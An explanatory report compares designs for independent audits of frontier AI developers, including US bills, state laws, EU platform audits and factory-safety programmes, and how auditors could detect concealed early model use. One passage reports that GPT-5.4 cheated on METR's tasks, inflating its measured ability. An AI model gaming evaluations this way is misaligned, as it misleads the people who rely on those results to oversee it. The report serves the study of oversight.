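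The bill would weaken another incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small nonprofits might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But a verifier that was merely careless would have little to fear from the courts, so the public would depend on the Commerce Department to notice and revoke its licence.

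The July text also seems to contain a drafting error. The list of violations that carry a daily fine leaves out the duty to keep records but includes a subsection on state attorneys general that places no duty on developers. The government could still ask a court to order a company to comply, but such an order cannot restore deleted files.

Miranda Bogen, who leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would provide some of these tools. It would give a company 14 days to explain how it would respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. It would also let the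 Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill has sponsors from both parties and OpenAI supports it, but it had not become law by late November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The bill would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers, according to BillTrack50, so it could replace the Illinois audits before they begin.

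### California and New York

California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an outside audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) noted in July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise contrasts laws that rely on developers' own accounts with the Illinois law, which requires someone else to check those accounts. The three states' laws otherwise share most definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so California and New York could add an audit requirement without redesigning their laws.

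California legislators have considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, and so a reason to open their files voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures could help companies and regulators avoid bad auditors, but would not give auditors access to more evidence.

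### The White House Accord

The Accord asks that an independent committee of each company's board receive the outside evaluator's results and make sure the company fixes any problems. This could help when managers would prefer to ignore an auditor's findings. But the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and each company can decide what its auditor sees.

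The signatories accept that the Accord's measures could later become law, but some important companies have not signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU already requires audits in a related industry. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Meta's and Google's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

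Article 37 gives these auditors access to all relevant data and to the company's premises, and the company must answer their questions. An auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and must not audit the same platform for more than 10 years in a row. Illinois has no equivalent of either rule. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor cannot examine something or reach an opinion on it, the report must explain why.

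These rules still leave the platform with a lot of influence, because it chooses and pays the auditor and much of the evidence comes from its own systems. For example, an auditor checking whether a platform handles users' complaints promptly has to start with the platform's complaint records. Outsiders can partly check this by submitting their own complaints, but they cannot see how the platform handled everyone else's.

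The Digital Services Act also gives the Commission powers that it lacks over AI models. Under Article 69, its officials can enter a platform's premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms or files during an inspection. The article does not require them to warn the platform first. Under Article 72, the Commission can order a platform to preserve documents, but the platform keeps them.

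EU product-safety law allows national authorities to inspect sites unannounced, and the AI Act extends that law to AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But Articles 91 and 92 of the Act do not let the Commission enter an AI developer's offices and seal a general-purpose model's logs before anyone can change them.

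## Which audit designs do writers consider necessary?

A legal right to see evidence leaves open who should inspect it, how staff can report what the records omit, and what happens to a company that fails an audit. Most writers on auditing want auditors to be independent of the company and to see confidential material. They disagree about how much auditors should cooperate with the company and whether private firms should conduct the audits.

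### Garment factories under a binding agreement

The Bangladesh Accord, which retailers signed after the Rana Plaza collapse, combined repeated safety inspections with an obligation to repair what the inspectors found. It began in 2013 as a five-year agreement and has continued under later agreements. Inspectors check fire, electrical and boiler safety, as well as the building's structure, which ordinary social audits could leave out.

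The RMG Sustainability Council in Bangladesh now runs the inspections. Brands, trade unions and manufacturers each hold six of the 18 seats on its board, according to the International Accord, so none has a majority. The council also returns to factories to check repairs and look for new hazards, trains safety committees and takes complaints from workers (International Accord, 2024). Anyone can search the International Accord's website for a factory's inspection reports and repair plan, whereas the public rarely sees an ordinary social audit.

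Brands that sign the Accord have to stop buying from factories that don't comply. By 2018 the Accord had cut off 96 suppliers, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*.

The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards at the 1,773 factories covered at the end of June 2026. Factories said they had fixed 88 per cent of them, but inspectors had confirmed repairs for only 81 per cent, a gap of roughly 11,000 hazards. Some of these repairs may be awaiting inspection, but a programme that relied on the factories' own reports would have published the higher figure. Nearly 40 per cent of the hazards were not recorded in the initial inspections, so a single visit to each factory would have missed many of them, although some may have arisen later.

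The confirmed rate is not much higher than the 80 per cent in FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* from November 2017, but the two figures are not comparable because inspectors have since added new hazards and the International Accord has revised how it calculates the rate. Some repairs have clearly been slow. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reported that, over a decade after the collapse, only 665 of 1,800 factories had fixed every hazard from their first inspection. That number may be unreliable, because FashionUnited gave the same figure in 2017 for factories that had fixed at least 90 per cent.

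A campaigner told Devex that about 40 workers had died in safety incidents in garment factories in the five years after the Rana Plaza collapse, which killed about 1,100. One disaster is a poor baseline, so this comparison can't show how many lives the Accord saved. A parallel programme called the Alliance had also cut off suppliers, 168 in total. Under the Alliance, 90 per cent of problems had been fixed, compared with 84 per cent under the Accord at the time. This makes it hard to tell which part of the Accord's design mattered most, but a factory could lose its customers under either programme.

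### Farms that can lose their buyers

The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida's tomato farms, relies more heavily on workers for evidence. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers' *2017 Annual Report* (2018) describes the programme's first full season, in 2011–12. Monitors used questionnaires and audits announced in advance to see how far each farm met the code of conduct, and found nearly all the farms deficient. Announcing the audits probably did little harm at that stage, because a farm can't build a new management system in a few days. The programme also opened its 24-hour complaint line to workers across the state.

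A suspended farm cannot sell to participating buyers until a new audit confirms that it has fixed the problems, according to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers. Growers also promise not to retaliate against workers who complain, and auditors check whether they keep that promise. FreshFruitPortal's *U.S.: Fair Food Program releases 2017 annual report* says auditors found no evidence of retaliation or threats on nearly 85 per cent of farms that season. Presumably they found some on the rest, so workers were not fully protected. By then the programme had suspended seven growers, and four had returned.

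These figures come from the programme itself. The Fair Food Standards Council audits the farms, and its staff also write the reports, including the *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025).

No comparable group of buyers has agreed to cut off an AI developer, but a large customer could make its contract depend on an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence.

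### Access first, or power to change things?

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 American audit and inspection schemes, covering subjects from financial statements to nursing homes. Every scheme gave the auditor some way to see confidential information. Outsiders who examined AI products usually had no such right and sometimes faced legal threats, as when Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to researchers studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues consider this lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing.

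These writers do not think access is enough. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences, they argue, a third-party audit may be no different from a company checking itself. They would prefer a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also want a register of audit results, so that a company can't use a nondisclosure agreement to hide a bad report.

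In every scheme Raji and colleagues studied where the company chose and paid a third-party auditor, an official body had to accredit or recognise the auditor. They favour accreditation, usually by a non-governmental body, over a government licence. They cite several studies in which stricter or looser licensing made no meaningful difference to the quality of American accountants, and warn that licensing can reduce the number of people available. The FRONTIER Act would go against this advice by licensing verifiers.

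The case for training inspectors is stronger. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit of an AI system, and interviewed industry leaders. Ninety-five per cent of respondents wanted the law to require audits, though only 42 per cent wanted this for all AI systems. Formal accreditation of auditors came near the bottom of 13 options for regulation, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend a formal system for evaluating auditors, and possibly accrediting them.

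Among the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, more lacked power than access.

| What auditors needed but lacked | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to fix problems by a set time | 65% |
| The ability to require changes before release | 53% |
| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Access to its technical inputs | 35% |

Eighty per cent of the auditors surveyed had recommended changes that the company never made. Most respondents were in the United States, and the sample was too small to represent all auditors. Auditors also stand to gain from a law that requires more audits. But their complaint about unfixed problems is consistent with the evidence from factories, where buyers often did not want to pay for repairs.

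### What to do when a company refuses or stays silent

Brundage and colleagues put more weight on finding out whether a company has left something out. They suggest that auditors take random samples of logs, compare public documents with private ones and use compute accounting. They also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company (an adverse inference), and a fair arbitration process to settle disagreements.

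They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent for "adverse inference", but those standards are milder than the term may suggest. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence usually qualifies her opinion or declines to give one, but she doesn't treat the missing documents as proof of fraud.

Arbitration can make a company's refusal to hand over evidence a stronger warning sign, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies are hiding early use of a model, and six of those 10 refuse to hand over a log. Nine of the 90 honest companies also refuse, to protect trade secrets. Six of the 15 companies that refuse, or 40 per cent, are hiding something, compared with 10 per cent of all companies. A refusal is therefore a warning sign, but most companies that refuse are honest. If an arbitrator then accepted the reasons of only seven companies, all of them honest, six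 of the remaining eight, or 75 per cent, would be hiding something.

Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for employees to report concerns, and bounties for those who do, to uncover evidence that the auditor never knew to ask for. Whistleblowing is most likely to expose secrets that many people know. If 20 people know about an undisclosed model and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95^20). If only two people know, the chance is about 10 per cent.

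This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but a single dismissal could frighten all 20 into silence. A reporting channel therefore needs some check on how the company treats the people who use it. The Fair Food Program's auditors look for retaliation on every farm. An auditor of an AI developer could check, some months later, what had happened to the employees who spoke to her. Bounties may attract exaggerated or invented reports, so the auditor would still have to corroborate what she heard.

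### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to inspect the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of public companies. The AI body would accredit auditors, fine them for serious violations, withdraw their accreditation, and write standards subject to government approval. It could test an audit by having another auditor repeat it with equivalent access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

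The body would be outside government so that it could pay enough to attract experts. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing, so that no one government or industry controlled it.

Raji and colleagues cite some evidence that this kind of oversight works. One study found that PCAOB inspections improved audits by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Another found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect. Most of the uninspected ones audited foreign companies, which may explain part of the difference.

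So few organisations can do the work that losing even one weak auditor might leave some AI companies with nobody suitable to audit them, and an oversight body might therefore hesitate to withdraw accreditation. Publicising an auditor's deficiencies would be a milder sanction. The PCAOB keeps some deficiencies secret if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to improve, but people who relied on its earlier work may never learn about the problem.

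### The developers' approach

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a more cooperative arrangement, based on what the forum's member companies do or have considered. Assessors can check a developer's tests by repeating them or reviewing their design. They can also test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when and how deeply to involve assessors.

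Assessors can find real mistakes by repeating a developer's tests or reviewing its evidence. Repeating a test may reveal that the developer scored it wrongly or that slightly different wording changes the result. A reviewer may notice that a hacking test mainly measures skill at puzzles. But checking whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion does not show whether the developer supplied all of it. The Frontier Model Forum's report excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, so it does not claim to solve this problem.

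OpenAI's 2026 playbook for outside evaluators is mainly about getting valid test results. It recommends that evaluators say whether they are testing what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models, and then check for anything that distorts the score. For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded the successes that came from cheating.

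Independent custody of OpenAI's records would not have corrected that estimate, and better tests of GPT-5.4 would not show when employees first used it. The playbook does not cover who keeps the evidence, whether inspections are announced, or checks on the company's own conduct, so it can complement the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose but cannot replace them.

### Do audits just make companies look responsible?

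Some critics fear that a company can advertise an audit and carry on as before. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired an auditor who reviewed the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its models or data. HireVue made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the report, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed that its system was perfectly accurate across demographic groups when tested with a civil liberties group's method. As Raji and colleagues point out, this claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected people's faces.

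*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and venture capital to shape the field, and urges researchers to ask whose idea of auditing they are promoting. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator fits that expectation.

Diakopoulos replies, in effect, that critics should not expect an audit to change a company by itself. An audit produces information that regulators, courts, customers or campaigners have to use. This is a fair description of what an auditor does, but much of the critics' case still holds if nobody else has the power or will to act.

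Some audits have led to change, which is a better reply to the critics. After outside researchers published *Gender Shades*, an audit of facial analysis systems, the US standards agency NIST began to measure demographic differences in its own tests. It found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Repeated audits also showed that Facebook's job and housing adverts continued to discriminate after the company said they would stop. In both cases the auditors could publish without the company's permission. The critics' objection therefore applies most strongly to an audit that the company controls and that has no consequences.

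### Testing the claim about early use

An auditor needs different safeguards for different kinds of failure. Suppose a developer lists 12 models it built this year and claims that nobody used any of them before its safety review was complete. For each row of the table, the auditor also needs everything in the rows above.

| To catch | Evidence | Custody | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest error | The date of each safety sign-off and of the first query to each model | The company's own copies | An announced visit |
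| Negligence | Test queries to check the logging, and interviews with the staff responsible | The company's own copies, with a duty to keep them | An announced visit, but the auditor chooses teams and interviewees on the day |
| Selective disclosure | A list of models that does not depend on the company's selection, and a protected channel for staff | Hashes of models and logs, held outside the company from the start | A window of dates, with no warning of which systems she will search |
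| Deception | A second record of use, a witness, or a second audit team | Copies that nobody at the company can change | None for key requests and visits |

To catch an honest error, the auditor can sort the whole log by date and check whether the first query to each of the 12 models came before that model's sign-off. If any did, the claim is false. She doesn't need to read a sample of the log, and an announced visit is enough because nobody is trying to hide the query.

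To detect negligence, an auditor has to test whether the log would have recorded early use, and ask the people who were supposed to enforce the rule what they did. If a manager chose which teams she tested, he might pick the best-run ones.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect because the records for all 12 models may be genuine while a thirteenth model is missing. The auditor could search the company's storage for files of model weights and trace each one to a training run. If the files came from 15 runs and the listed models account for only 12, the company would have to explain the other three. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments that nobody used. If the auditor announced which storage system she would search, somebody could move the files first.

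Outside custody first matters at this step. If the company had sent an outside body a hash of each model when saving it, the company could not later drop one of those models from the list unnoticed. But it could still have failed to register a model, so the auditor also needs the storage search and the staff channel.

If somebody deleted a query from the log, an earlier hash or copy of the log held outside the company would expose the change. But if an engineer used a server that kept no log and then wiped it, the auditor would need a witness or another trace, such as a record of network traffic. Without either, nothing in the table would detect an afternoon's use of the server.

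The first two rows require permission and enough time, but no new technology. On the scale of AI Assurance Levels (AAL), auditors can detect most concealment at AAL-3 but need AAL-4 to detect extremely sophisticated deception. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. But those levels apply to a company's systems and practices as a whole, and checking one claim about 12 models is a much smaller task. A company could begin depositing hashes and allowing storage searches now.

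### Where the proposals differ

The Frontier Model Forum and writers who propose stricter audits agree that assessors need independent judgement, clear methods and relevant expertise. The proposals differ more on who controls the audit.

| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | A council of brands, unions and manufacturers runs the inspections | Repairs to a timetable, or loss of orders |
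| Fair Food Program | The programme has its own monitor | A correction plan, or suspension |
| Raji and colleagues | Preferably a regulator or accreditation body | An entry in a register that regulators can use |
| Brundage and colleagues | Preferably not the company | Recommendations, with at least a summary made public |
| Frontier Model Forum | The developer | The developer decides |

**Cooperation.** Developers know their systems best, and the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers and developers to exchange feedback throughout an assessment. Raji and colleagues warn about the "cooperative audit" of pymetrics, another hiring software company, in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. These positions are easier to reconcile if the auditor accepts the developer's help in setting up a model properly but chooses for herself which questions to ask and which records to open.

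An auditor who stays with one company learns more about it each year but may also become more lenient. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence for compulsory rotation of auditors as mixed. One study of financial auditing found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected more past accounts in the first two years after a change.

**Private or public auditors.** Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most audits under public oversight, because they doubt governments have the expertise or can move fast enough. Raji and colleagues also think governments lack the capacity for a fully public system in the near term, but they would let journalists, law firms and public interest groups conduct audits alongside academics and companies. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) also calls audits by researchers and civil society vital.

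Writers disagree partly about who counts as a third party. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve the term for auditors who have no contract with the company. By that definition, METR and Apollo Research are second parties when they work inside OpenAI under an agreement. Auditors without a contract are freer to publish, and their audits of a product they could examine from outside changed NIST's tests. They could not check the claim about early use, because the access logs are inside the company.
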